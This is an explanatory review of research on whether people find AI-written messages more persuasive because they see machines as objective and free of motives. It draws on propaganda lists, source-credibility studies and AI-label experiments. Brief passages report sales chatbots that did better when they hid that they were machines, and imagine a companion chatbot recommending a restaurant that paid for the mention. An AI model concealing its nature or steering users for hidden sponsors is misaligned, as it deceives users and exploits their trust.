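# How AI systems persuade by being perceived as machines, and how manipulation taxonomies should classify it

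## What do lists of persuasion techniques leave out?

Persuasion is influence on what someone believes or does that the person could, at least in theory, resist. For most of a century, psychologists, teachers and advertisers have listed its techniques, which are things a speaker does in a message to persuade, such as frightening the audience or claiming that an offer is about to run out. They compiled these lists with human speakers in mind. Chatbots can use many of the same techniques, but they may also persuade because people see them as objective, without motives, articulate and informed about everything. This second kind of influence is perception-based, meaning that it comes from what the audience believes about the speaker rather than from the message.

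Take a short paragraph against rent control, the legal capping of what landlords may charge:

> A cap on rents helps tenants who already have a flat. It also makes letting less profitable, so some owners sell, others put off repairs, and developers build less. Some years later there are fewer flats to let, so the cap that helped existing tenants has made it harder for other people to find a flat.

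Suppose three people read the same argument about rents. The first believes that a campaigner for a landlords' association wrote it, and so has an obvious reason to discount it. The second believes that the author is a university economist, and may trust her training but wonder about her politics. The third got the argument from a chatbot in answer to a question, and may think that the chatbot has no financial or political stake and has read everything ever published about rents. If the third reader ends up more convinced than the first, the wording cannot explain the difference, because both read the same words. The evidence on whether this happens is divided.

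### The two classic lists

*How to Detect Propaganda* (1937) contains the best-known early list, which has seven devices. It was a newsletter from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, a non-profit that taught Americans to examine propaganda for themselves. Name calling attaches a bad name to a person or idea so that the audience condemns it without looking at the evidence, and glittering generalities do the reverse with words like "freedom". Transfer links the propagandist's programme to the prestige of something people revere, such as a church or a flag. A testimonial is someone vouching for the programme. Plain folks is an attempt to seem ordinary, as when a politician pitches hay or raids the kitchen for apple pie in front of newspapermen. Card stacking covers omission, distortion and outright lies, and the band wagon is the claim that everybody is doing it.

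Nearly all these descriptions are about something "the propagandist" or "he" does. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938) also included intention in its definition of propaganda. In its collected letters, it defined propaganda as expression "deliberately designed to influence" others toward predetermined ends, and contrasted the propagandist, who wants to put something across, with the scientist, who wants to discover the truth.

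The psychologist Robert Cialdini wrote for the people doing the persuading. *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion* (Cialdini, 2001) gave managers six principles: liking, reciprocity, social proof (people follow others like themselves), consistency, authority and scarcity. *The Science of Persuasion*, a page from his organisation, Influence At Work, now lists a seventh, unity. The 2001 article tells managers how to apply each principle. For example, it advises them to give what they want to receive, and to make their expertise known rather than assume that others can see it. At one hospital it describes, stroke patients kept dropping their exercises once they went home. They knew about their doctors' training but not their physical therapists'. The therapy director hung her staff's diplomas and awards on the walls, and compliance rose by 34%.

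These lists do take account of the audience's beliefs, and they include beliefs about the speaker when a speaker can influence those beliefs. Cialdini's principles are, on their face, statements about audiences ("people defer to experts"), and some of his evidence involves no act of persuasion. For example, he cites a 1963 study in which people bought insurance more readily from a salesperson who resembled them in age, religion, politics or even smoking habits. But when Cialdini turns this finding into advice, he recommends an act, which is to uncover similarities early.

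The rent-control paragraph contains no name-calling, patriotic symbols, appeals to popularity or gifts. The closest match on either list is card stacking, because the paragraph omits the value of a secure tenancy to the people who have one and the existence of schemes that exempt new buildings. A critic could fairly object to these omissions, but they are the same whoever wrote the paragraph, so they can't explain a difference between the three readers.

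### What readers believe about the speaker

Researchers have studied that difference since the mid-20th century as source credibility, or how expert and trustworthy an audience takes a speaker to be. The division into expertise and trustworthiness comes from the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues. Crano and Riffat's *The Demise of Trust* describes expertise as the source's perceived capacity to produce valid information, and says trustworthiness depends on whether the source wants to inform or to persuade for its own gain. People generally find a source less credible if it stands to profit from their agreement, however much it knows. A well-meaning source that knows little also has low credibility.

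Hovland and Weiss (1951) ran an experiment close to the rent-control example in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale students a booklet of four articles on current controversies and varied the name at the end of each. An article on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine carried the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and of *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, in others. Five days earlier, 93.7% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy. Hovland and Weiss measured net change of opinion, which is the percentage of cases in which a reader moved toward the article's position minus the percentage in which a reader moved away. Across all four topics, it was 23.0% under the trusted names and 6.6% under the distrusted ones.

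The students learned about as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones. On a factual quiz, they got 84.0% of the items right after reading a trusted source and 81.5% after a distrusted one, a gap well within chance. So a distrusted name changed what they were willing to conclude from the facts, even though they had taken them in.

The main analysis rests on only 61 students, and the effect was uneven. For submarines, the net change was 36.0% under Oppenheimer's name and zero under *Pravda*'s. On the future of cinemas, a movie-gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine, 16.7% against 12.9%. The advantage of a good name had also shrunk a month later, when the students tended to separate the content from its source and their scepticism toward the distrusted material had faded. Crano and Riffat describe a 1968 experiment by Brewer and Crano in which a highly credible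 source changed attitudes more the further its message lay from the reader's own view. That distance made almost no difference when the source had low credibility. If that carries over to rent control, the author's name should matter most for a reader who strongly favours the cap.

Two theories from the 1980s became the dominant explanations of why an author's name can sway readers who have the arguments in front of them. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo held that people take a "central" route when they have the motive and the ability to weigh arguments, and a "peripheral" route, relying on simple cues, when they lack either. Shelly Chaiken drew a similar line between systematic processing and heuristic processing, which relies on rules of thumb such as "experts are usually right". A tenant whose rent depends on a vote may examine every sentence of a paragraph about it, while someone who lives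 in another city may only look at who wrote it. The two modes can also operate together, since the author's identity can affect how a careful reader judges the arguments.

Readers also draw on what the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright called persuasion knowledge, which is what people have learned from a lifetime of advertisements and sales pitches about how others try to influence them. When people recognise an attempt to persuade, the same words can mean something different to them, and they often resist. Similarly, Hovland and Weiss had earlier reported that an army orientation film shifted opinion less among viewers who thought its purpose was propagandistic than among those who thought it was informational. Hovland and Weiss noted that the suspicious viewers may simply have been people whom mass media seldom move, so they went on to assign the sources themselves.

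The Institute's seven devices were, in effect, a school course in persuasion knowledge. They protect readers only if something prompts them to look for the devices. The words "landlords' association" prompt readers before the first sentence. A chatbot's answer to a reader's own question may not, particularly if the reader already considers the chatbot a scientist rather than a propagandist, in the Institute's terms.

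### Rational persuasion and manipulation

None of this is enough to make the chatbot's influence manipulative. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves them to judge. Manipulation exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making or misrepresents things. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from Google DeepMind that also maps the mechanisms by which AI systems persuade, uses similar wording. It adds that manipulative output must be likely to degrade the person's autonomy in deciding, or the quality or integrity of the decision.

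Philosophers disagree about what else manipulation requires. El-Sayed and colleagues quote Daniel Susser and his co-authors, who hold that it is intentional and covert, and note that Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples to the claim that it must be covert. Their own definition counts output as manipulative if it is likely to have the effect, even if the influence is neither hidden nor intended. They also concede that manipulation is hard to separate from rational persuasion in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence on the benefits of exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

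Exploiting heuristics is manipulative under the definition, but relying on one can be sensible. Cialdini calls a well-chosen expert a valuable and efficient shortcut to good decisions, and he says the diplomas on the wall informed the patients because the expertise was real. A reader who gives the economist's paragraph extra weight because of her training is using a shortcut well. The harder case is a reader who applies the shortcut, unprompted, to a speaker that may not merit it, when nobody set out to exploit him.

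### Three senses of "machine-specific"

An influence can be specific to machines in a weak, moderate or strong sense, and people debating whether AI persuasion is new often conflate the three.

In the weak sense, a familiar human principle has a new trigger. People defer to experts, and some now count chatbots as experts. Cialdini's authority principle covers this deference but not how it arises, because no one has to present credentials for readers to assume the chatbot is an expert. They may assume this because of the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people take what comes from a machine to be objective, accurate and free of personal motive.

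In the middling sense, a cue has lost its usual link to knowledge. A person needs some knowledge of housing markets to write a clear and orderly paragraph about them, so readers who treat good prose as a sign of knowledge are often right. A language model can write such a paragraph whether or not the content is true. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Asked why we should protect the moon's environment, GPT-3 wrote composed sentences about a fragile ecosystem of unique plants and animals. Its successor, GPT-4, answered the question sensibly, and few readers would believe that the moon has plants anyway. But a false sentence about vacancy rates can read just as smoothly, and most readers could not catch the error. Ghostwriters and confidence tricksters had already weakened the link between good prose and knowledge, and language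 models have weakened it much further.

The strong sense covers only the belief that the speaker has no motives, something no human speaker can claim under their own identity. People can come close. A chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly recounts a 1966 study by Walster, Aronson, Abrahams and Rottman in which a criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, presumably because he had nothing to gain by it. The economist could disclose that she is neither a tenant nor a landlord, but she would still have other motives, such as her career, her party and her friends with mortgages. A reader can suppose that nobody is there to want anything only when the speaker is a machine. That can still mislead the reader, since the companies that build chatbots have interests of their own. Burtell and Woodside imagine a companion chatbot that answers "What should I get for dinner?"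 with the name of a restaurant that has paid for the mention.

A human propagandist can also exploit this last belief, because readers respond to who they think the author is, even when they are wrong. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes research in which every participant talked with ChatGPT-4o, but the researchers told some that they were talking with a human expert and others that they were talking with a layperson. The landlords' campaigner could do the reverse, posting his paragraph as a chatbot's answer to gain whatever credibility readers give machines.

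A human writer can get the credit people give a machine only by lying about who wrote the words. That lie is itself a persuasion technique, which the Institute for Propaganda Analysis would have classed as card stacking and El-Sayed and colleagues would count as misrepresentation. A chatbot writing under its own name gets the same credit without anyone saying anything false.

### Capacities are a different matter

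Much of the worry about AI persuasion is about what the systems can do and has little to do with these beliefs. Burtell and Woodside point out that an AI system can draft many replies and pick the most persuasive, never tires of a conversation, costs little to run and can fit its message to each of millions of people. El-Sayed and colleagues add that it can adjust its approach as the user responds, and can shift a view over a long exchange in steps too small to notice. These capacities would help even a system that everybody mistook for a human. The rent-control paragraph, which is the same few sentences for every reader, uses none of them.

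What an AI system can do and what users believe about it are easy to confuse because they appear in the same lists. Burtell and Woodside's reasons why AI might persuade better than people include both tirelessness and the ability to play a role, and they observe that a model answering as a mental health professional may win more confidence than it deserves. Playing the role is a capacity, but the extra confidence comes from what the user believes about the speaker. Breadth of knowledge also involves both. A chatbot that knows a great deal about housing can build a better argument, whoever readers think wrote it, but the impression that it knows everything can help only while they think the author is a machine. In principle, an experimenter can separate the two effects by keeping the words the same and changing what readers believe about who wrote them.

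## Why do people presume that machines are objective?

The third reader of the rent-control paragraph assumed, without being told, that the chatbot had no stake in the matter. This is an example of the machine heuristic, an idea from *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008), a chapter on how young people judge what they find online. People using the heuristic reason that if a machine chose a news story, the choice must be objective and free from ideological bias. Researchers have since applied the idea to machines that write news, check facts and handle money, and their results conflict on how much it affects what people believe.

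### From cue to judgement

MAIN stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, four features of digital media that can affect whether people find content credible. The machine heuristic belongs under agency, which is about who or what users take to be the source. The source is often unclear online, since a news item may reach someone through a reporter, a newspaper, a website that collects headlines and a friend's email. Sundar notes that people commonly say they got something "off the computer", and he thinks these people see the computer itself as the source.

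In Sundar's model, a feature of the technology gives the user a cue, which triggers a rule of thumb. The user applies that rule to judge how good the content is, and so how far to believe it. His example is a shopping site that invites visitors to chat live with an agent. The invitation brings "service" to mind, and the visitor concludes that a site with good service probably has good information too.

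With a chatbot, the cue may be the product's name or an answer that appears within seconds. This cue triggers the belief that machines don't take sides, and the reader concludes that the paragraph on rents is fair without having to ask whether it left anything out.

Users apply a rule of thumb only if they have the cue in mind when judging the content and the rule comes to mind easily, as it does for people who use it often. The rule must also be relevant to what they are judging. Objectivity is relevant to a claim about housing supply, for example, but has little to do with whether a condolence letter is good.

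The machine heuristic also affects careful readers. A reader who notices that the rent-control paragraph ignores exemptions for new buildings might call the omission slant if a landlord wrote it, but simplification if a chatbot did. Most people don't notice that they are applying a heuristic. They just feel that the message is credible, so asking them why they believed it won't reveal much.

### Is the explanation circular?

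The original evidence for the heuristic was an experiment that Sundar had published with Clifford Nass in 2001. They gave people identical online news stories and varied who had supposedly selected them: news editors, the computer, other users or the participants themselves. People rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had. Sundar later wrote that the machine heuristic was probably the reason.

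This is weak evidence for a general belief that machines are objective. *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025) points out that the computer had no similar advantage over editors on credibility, liking or representativeness, and that selecting a story is a different task from writing one. Participants liked other users best as selectors, which Sundar attributes to a bandwagon heuristic.

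The researchers in that experiment also didn't measure what participants believed about machines. Attributing a machine's higher ratings to the machine heuristic is circular if those ratings are the only evidence that anyone used the heuristic. If researchers can also explain lower ratings by a negative version of the heuristic, no result could count against the theory. Waddell finds that most studies of automated news assume, without testing, that the heuristic caused a difference between human and machine authors.

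Researchers can answer this by measuring the belief separately. If the theory is right, people who hold it strongly should react more to a machine than people who don't. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, tested this with 160 people who had to book a flight through either a machine or a human chat agent. According to Penn State's account of the experiment, *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the agent found a flight and then asked for the participants' credit card details. Participants reported whether they intended to provide them. The researchers measured the belief by having participants respond to five statements about interacting with machines.

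People were more willing to give their card details to the machine than to the human agent. Those who believed more strongly in the heuristic were more willing to give them to the machine than those who believed less strongly, but the two groups did not differ in what they would tell the human agent. This matters because if the five statements had only identified trusting people, the stronger believers should have been more open with the human agent too.

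However, the study measured only a stated intention, and the belief differed from Sundar's original. Sundar and Kim defined the heuristic as a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. Penn State suggests that people may think machines don't gossip or try to use their information illegally. Someone could trust a machine with a card number for this reason and still expect its account of rent control to be biased.

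### A scale with flattering and unflattering parts

Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, set out to define the belief properly and build a standard measure of it. They wrote statements based on their definition and an open-ended survey of 270 people, then gave the statements to 448 people to see which answers went together. They checked whether the same pattern held in another 411 people. The resulting seven-item scale measures how strongly someone holds the machine heuristic.

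They also found six groups of words that people use to describe machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. These groups are "formative" indicators, which means that together they make up a person's idea of a machine but need not correlate with each other. Someone can think that machines are very efficient and not at all fair. The seven items, by contrast, all reflect one underlying belief, so a person who holds it strongly should tend to agree with all of them.

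At least two of the six groups, rigid and superfluous, are negative. The same cue can therefore help or harm a machine's credibility, depending on which part of the belief it brings to mind. A reader who thinks of machines as fair may find the chatbot's paragraph on rents more credible, while one who thinks of them as rigid may suspect that the chatbot has recited a textbook and missed what losing a home means to a tenant. Even a single trait can have both effects, because having no feelings about an issue looks like impartiality to one person and lack of understanding to another.

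Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Agency in Fact-Checking* that positive and negative beliefs about machines cancelled each other out. They showed 506 people in Beijing a mock social media post promoting a conspiracy theory, either about a Chinese plane crash or Pfizer mutating the Covid-19 virus for profit. The post named either a human journalist or an AI as its author and carried a warning from either a human or an AI fact-checker. Participants rated the author on positive statements, such as "is error free" and "has machine-like objectivity", and negative ones, such as "is mechanistic" and "lacks human intuition".

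The AI byline raised the positive rating by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Each additional point was associated with 0.33 points more credibility for the article on a seven-point scale, which implies a gain of about 0.18 (0.54 × 0.33). The byline also raised the negative rating by 1.03 points, and each additional point was associated with 0.20 points less credibility, a loss of about 0.21. The gain and loss nearly cancel out, and the AI byline had no significant overall effect on credibility.

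An experimenter who had measured only credibility would have concluded that readers didn't care who the author was. But the analysis is weaker evidence than it appears. Lan and colleagues randomly assigned the bylines but not the beliefs about the author, so people who found the article credible may have rated its author more favorably as a result. Agreeing with some of the statements is also close to saying that the author is a machine, so it is unsurprising that people called an AI more "mechanistic" than a journalist.

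### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

Researchers who study decision-making found a similar split in how people use advice. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore named one side of it algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or how popular a song would become, and then received advice. They relied on the advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

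Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in 2015. Their participants saw forecasts made by an algorithm, a human, both or neither, then chose whether to stake their pay on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. People who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. The algorithm still made mistakes, and people lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

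The two findings are compatible because Logg and her colleagues mostly studied people who had no record of the algorithm's errors, whereas Dietvorst and his colleagues produced aversion by showing people the errors. Positive beliefs about machines may even make people lose confidence more sharply. If people expect a machine to be "error free", as Lan and colleagues put it, a single mistake proves them wrong, while nobody expects a human forecaster to be perfect.

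In the 2019 experiments, the preference for the algorithm also weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, and professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did. Dietvorst and his colleagues reported in 2018 that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. The kind of task may also matter. Sundar expected that seeming like a machine would help with selecting news objectively, and that seeming like a person would help with social and emotional content.

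A machine gains little from seeming objective on a sales call, because it is plainly trying to sell something. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) analysed a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received calls from either chatbots or human workers. When chatbots did not disclose that they were machines, they sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start of the call that the caller was a chatbot cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%.

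Someone who asks a chatbot about rent control is more likely to trust it than distrust it, because they chose to ask and the question sounds factual. Algorithm aversion also depends on seeing a mistake, which a lay reader is unlikely to catch, though a housing economist might.

### Tests with news and fact-checks

Researchers have tested the heuristic most in news, where a machine byline has little effect on average. A 2020 meta-analysis of 12 experiments by Andreas Graefe and Nina Bohlken found no difference in credibility between human and automated authors. A later meta-analysis by Wang and Huang, summarised by Lan and colleagues, found a slight disadvantage for automated authors. These averages could combine opposite reactions that cancel out, like those in the Beijing experiment, or readers could mostly ignore bylines.

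Waddell tried to find out by measuring both attention to the byline and belief in the heuristic. In July 2023 he gave 820 Americans a short article on the weather or the stock market. The byline was either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter", and the same texts were used with both. Some versions gave only the figures, while others added a contentious reading of them, such as that high temperatures were evidence of climate change. Half the participants saw a notice beforehand that pointed out who had written the article.

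Many readers had indeed missed the byline. Without the notice, no more than 53% could say afterwards whether a human or an algorithm had written the article, compared with about 98% of those who saw it. People who saw the notice rated the human's article as more credible. Over the whole sample the gap was small, 5.24 against 5.04 on a seven-point scale. The gap was no wider for contentious articles, although a machine's reputation for neutrality should matter most on such topics.

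Waddell measured the heuristic by asking participants whether a story written by an algorithm must be objective and whether it must be free of bias. Average agreement was 2.89 out of 7, so participants tended to disagree. Those who agreed more found the article more credible, but reading an article attributed to an algorithm did not significantly raise agreement. The statements were strongly worded, though, and a reader who thinks algorithms are usually fairer than journalists could reasonably disagree that an algorithm's story "must" be free of bias.

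*Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) found a similar pattern among 233 people who saw a short tweet, either accurate or inaccurate, on the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the machine heuristic more strongly rated the source as more credible, more objective and less biased, and thought the claim more accurate. Whether the profile was human or AI made no significant difference in the full sample. It made a difference only among strong believers in the heuristic, in an analysis the researchers ran after seeing the main results, so that finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

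In the flight-booking experiment, believers were more open only with a machine, as one would expect if the machine triggers the belief. In the news experiment, however, endorsing the belief predicted favourable ratings overall, while the type of source did not. The measure of belief may have partly picked up a general readiness to trust what appears on a screen. Jung and colleagues propose another explanation, the "evanishing effect", in which people still recognise whether a source is human or AI but no longer consistently prefer either. If they are right, AI news has become ordinary enough that readers learn little from the label.

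Fact-checking should suit machines better, because it seems to call for accuracy and impartiality. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human fact-checkers in an experiment with 291 American adults. They also varied whether the checker looked for evidence, looked for telltale features of fake news, or used a method it did not explain. Trust depended on how strongly the interface evoked the positive belief that algorithms are more objective and precise than people, and the negative belief that they lack human subjective judgement. Checkers that relied on evidence were more likely to evoke the negative belief, even though people understood this method better than the feature-based one. People may think that weighing evidence requires human judgement and that spotting features does not.

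In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) had 480 people judge fact-checks from a human, an AI or the two working together. Both versions involving an AI triggered the machine heuristic more strongly than the human version did. Yet people rated the AI's fact-checks lower in quality and had more negative attitudes toward them, while collaboration between human and AI raised perceived quality. This counts against the simple theory that a machine label brings objectivity to mind and so raises credibility, because the AI-only fact-checks had the first effect without the second. People may have preferred the joint version because they wanted a machine's consistency along with a person's judgement, but the experiment does not establish this.

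Eun-Ju Lee, a communication researcher at Seoul National University, has a theory about when the machine heuristic operates. Interviewed by Lin and Chang (2025) in *Minding the source*, she points out that rules of thumb usually influence people most when they are thinking least. If the machine heuristic worked that way, people would treat machines and humans most differently when they weren't thinking about it, but older research found that they then treat computers much as they treat other people. Lee proposes that the heuristic operates only when people become mindful of the source, which happens when something goes against their expectations. Waddell's results partly fit this, since the byline mattered only after a notice drew attention to it, but the effect was a mild preference for the human. Lee says that her model still needs testing.

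### Who holds the belief most strongly?

People who distrust other people tend to think better of machines. Molina and Sundar (2024) found this in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, a study of content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from online platforms. Fear of AI, political ideology and "power usage" (a person's expertise and enthusiasm for technology) also helped predict whether someone would apply the positive or the negative version of the heuristic. The link with distrust makes sense if people like machines mainly because no human with an agenda is involved.

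The Beijing experiment also supports this. Lan and colleagues measured conspiratorial orientation, a general suspicion of human intentions, with statements such as one about powerful people using "shadowy means" for profit. The more suspicious participants were, the more precise and objective they found an AI fact-checker relative to a human one, and this perception was associated with a stronger intention to correct friends who shared the story. Among the least suspicious participants, the human fact-checker had an advantage that the AI's apparent objectivity did not explain. Across all participants, the average intention to correct others was almost identical, at 3.09 out of 5 with the AI and 3.06 with the human.

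An AI label may have a larger effect on suspicious people than the average suggests, but their trust in the machine can be misplaced. According to Penn State, Sundar warned that the people who develop and run a machine could use this trust to get personal information from unsuspecting users.

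## Does an AI label make a message more persuasive?

People's beliefs about machines matter for persuasion only if they change what people conclude from a message. Researchers test this with label experiments. Like Hovland and Weiss, they keep the text or chatbot the same and vary only the source label, which is what they tell participants about who is speaking. They assign labels at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and any difference in persuasion should come from what participants believe about the speaker.

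An experiment that varies only the label can't show whether AI writes better arguments than people do. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that when every item has the same real origin, researchers can estimate the effect of the label but not of the actual source. The two effects can go in opposite directions. In work by Elise Karinshak and colleagues, described in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, people rated an AI's pro-vaccination messages above those of the CDC, the US public health agency, when they didn't know who had written them, but preferred the CDC's when they did.

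A label also works only on people who notice and believe it, and it adds nothing for people who would have guessed correctly anyway. Roughly:

> effect of the label = (share who think an AI is speaking when they see the label − share who think so without it) × effect of thinking so

If a label raises the share of people who believe they are talking to a machine from 40% to 90%, the gap between the labeled and unlabeled groups will be half as large as the effect of the belief itself. If everybody already knows they are talking to a machine, the label will make no difference, even if the belief has a large effect.

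### Openness to the other side

The best evidence that an AI label helps persuasion concerns messages people disagree with. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reported four preregistered studies with about 2,100 participants (preregistered means the hypotheses and analyses were fixed in advance). In one, 457 people read a message on universal healthcare that opposed their own position. Those who thought ChatGPT had written it rated the source as less biased than those who thought another participant had (4.14 against 4.64), more informative (6.16 against 5.30) and less intent on persuading them (5.17 against 5.59).

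In a similar study with 449 people, the human source was a healthcare expert. Participants still rated ChatGPT as less biased and even slightly more informative, and the gap in perceived persuasive intent grew, with ChatGPT scoring 5.26 and the expert 6.54. These ratings are direct evidence of presumed neutrality, the belief that a chatbot has no side and no wish to persuade. The belief is only partial, though, since participants still saw some persuasive intent in ChatGPT.

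In one of the other two studies, 529 people read a message opposing their views on vaccination. They were more receptive to it, and more willing to share it and look for similar information, if they thought it came from Google's Bard chatbot rather than a social media influencer. In the other study, 665 people read a message opposing their views on gun control, from either an AI model or an advocacy group. Those in the AI condition were again more receptive, and they felt warmer toward people on the other side (40.52 versus 36.03 on a warmth scale).

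An influencer and an advocacy group both have obvious reasons to push a view. These studies therefore compare the reader who trusted a chatbot in the rent-control example with the one who suspected a landlords' campaigner. The chatbot's advantage may come mostly from the campaigner's bad reputation. The study with an expert avoids this problem, but it reports how people perceived the source, not how receptive they were. Lu and colleagues also describe as preliminary their evidence that the AI label helps to change attitudes.

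People may be more receptive to an opposing message when it comes from an AI, even if they don't generally want to hear from one. Zoizner and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted news attributed to AI as little as news from outlets on the opposing political side, and were equally reluctant to read it. They strongly preferred outlets on their own side. This is compatible with the results of Lu and colleagues, who gave every participant an unwelcome message and tested which source made people more receptive to it. People choosing what to read can avoid unwelcome messages altogether.

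### Did people change their minds?

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a short message by OpenAI's GPT-4o on one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Some participants were told that an "expert AI model" wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Support for the message's position, measured before and after reading on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it.

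Most people who saw a label believed it, so inattention can't explain the result. Part of the explanation may be that each message cited studies or reports and quoted a named authority. The message against geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate), for example, quoted the climate scientist Alan Robock. A reader who trusts Robock has a reason to believe the message whoever wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that authorship may matter less for factual, logical texts than for personal or emotional ones. The rent-control paragraph cites nobody, so its reader can judge it only by its argument and its author.

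The researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between messages attributed to a human expert and messages with no attribution, so the result is less specific to machines than it first appears. Hovland and Weiss found a large difference in 1951 when they compared sources that students trusted with sources they distrusted, whereas Gallegos and colleagues compared two sources that were both presented as experts. The texts may have been persuasive enough that neither label added much.

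In a conversation, a persuader can respond to what the other person believes. In Natasha Goel's experiment, 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief talked with ChatGPT-4o for up to five rounds. They were told they were talking with ChatGPT, an expert, or a fellow respondent who disagreed with them. The preprint, *Artificial Influence* (which shares its main title with Burtell and Woodside's paper), reports that certainty fell under all three labels and that 29% of participants switched to the accurate belief. Compared with the fellow-respondent label, the expert label reduced certainty significantly more, but the ChatGPT label did not.

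Goel and her colleagues also checked whether the ChatGPT label worked better on people who considered AI objective and knowledgeable, as it should have if those beliefs were the source of the label's influence. They found no sign of this, although Sundar and Kim found such a pattern when people decided whether to give a chatbot their card details. Goel notes that the source of the influence matters for how long AI will stay persuasive. If AI's influence depends on a reputation for objectivity, it would fade with that reputation, whereas influence that comes from content would survive and be easy for anyone to produce.

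These findings don't quite establish that an expert label is more persuasive than a ChatGPT label. One label's effect can differ significantly from that of the fellow respondent label while the other's does not, even if the two effects are close. The conversations also did not reduce certainty in a few beliefs common among Republicans, about the causes of climate change and the safety of Covid-19 vaccines.

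In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had reasons to expect an AI label to make a chatbot more persuasive. A chatbot has no party or home town to put people on guard, and people may find it less embarrassing to admit doubt to a machine than to another person. The researchers asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against each person's belief in a two-round conversation. The researchers varied whether they introduced the model as an AI or an "expert", and whether it wrote in a neutral or a human-like tone.

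Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference, alone or in combination. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the model persuaded people with facts and evidence, and that a human expert who could assemble the same facts would be as persuasive.

The contrast between the labels was weak because the researchers never said that the expert was human. At the end of the study, 45% of people in the expert group described their partner in a way that implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result held when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI, though excluding people based on what they thought afterwards can make the groups less comparable. More people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than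 the AI group (42.7%). When Boissin and colleagues assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind, they still found no effect of the label.

### Experiments in which the human label did better

Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, found that arguments were clearly less persuasive when attributed to AI. They showed 199 people in the UK short dialogues in which one character passes on an argument to another. In the health dialogue, Diane shows Robert a post recommending Celunova, an invented drug for stomach problems, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely Robert was to take it. GPT-4 wrote all the arguments, but the dialogues attributed them to an AI, an AI with specialist training, an average UK citizen or a professional in the field.

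| Stated source | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 76.75 | 69.28 | 73.16 |
| Average UK citizen | 71.18 | 62.67 | 66.48 |
| AI with specialist training | 57.28 | 55.00 | 61.72 |
| AI | 55.82 | 49.76 | 54.55 |

The professional significantly outscored both AIs in every field. The average citizen significantly outscored both AIs in health, only the ordinary AI in finance, and neither in politics. General attitudes toward AI did not change the effect of the label.

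However, Teigen and colleagues asked people to predict what a fictional character, Robert, would do, so the ratings may reflect how participants think *other* people feel about AI. A participant could expect Robert to be wary of an AI's post and still find the argument convincing herself. Participants may also have taken the human labels to mean that somebody had checked the claims about an unfamiliar drug.

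Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, measured changes in people's own beliefs and also found an advantage for a human label, though they had predicted the opposite. Their 554 participants, all from the US or UK, believed a conspiracy theory about Covid-19. People in two groups each debated the theory for three rounds with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers introduced to one group as an AI and to the other as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.06 points with the AI label and nearly twice as much with the human labels. A control group that talked about the fire department barely changed its views.

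Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and more inclined to force an opinion on them. These perceptions contradict those that Lu and colleagues found. They are also surprising because there is evidence that people who are suspicious of others tend to think better of machines, and believers in Covid-19 conspiracies should be suspicious of others. Within the AI group, participants who endorsed the machine heuristic more did change their minds more. But the researchers measured the heuristic after the debate, and losing an argument to a machine may lead people to rate machines lower.

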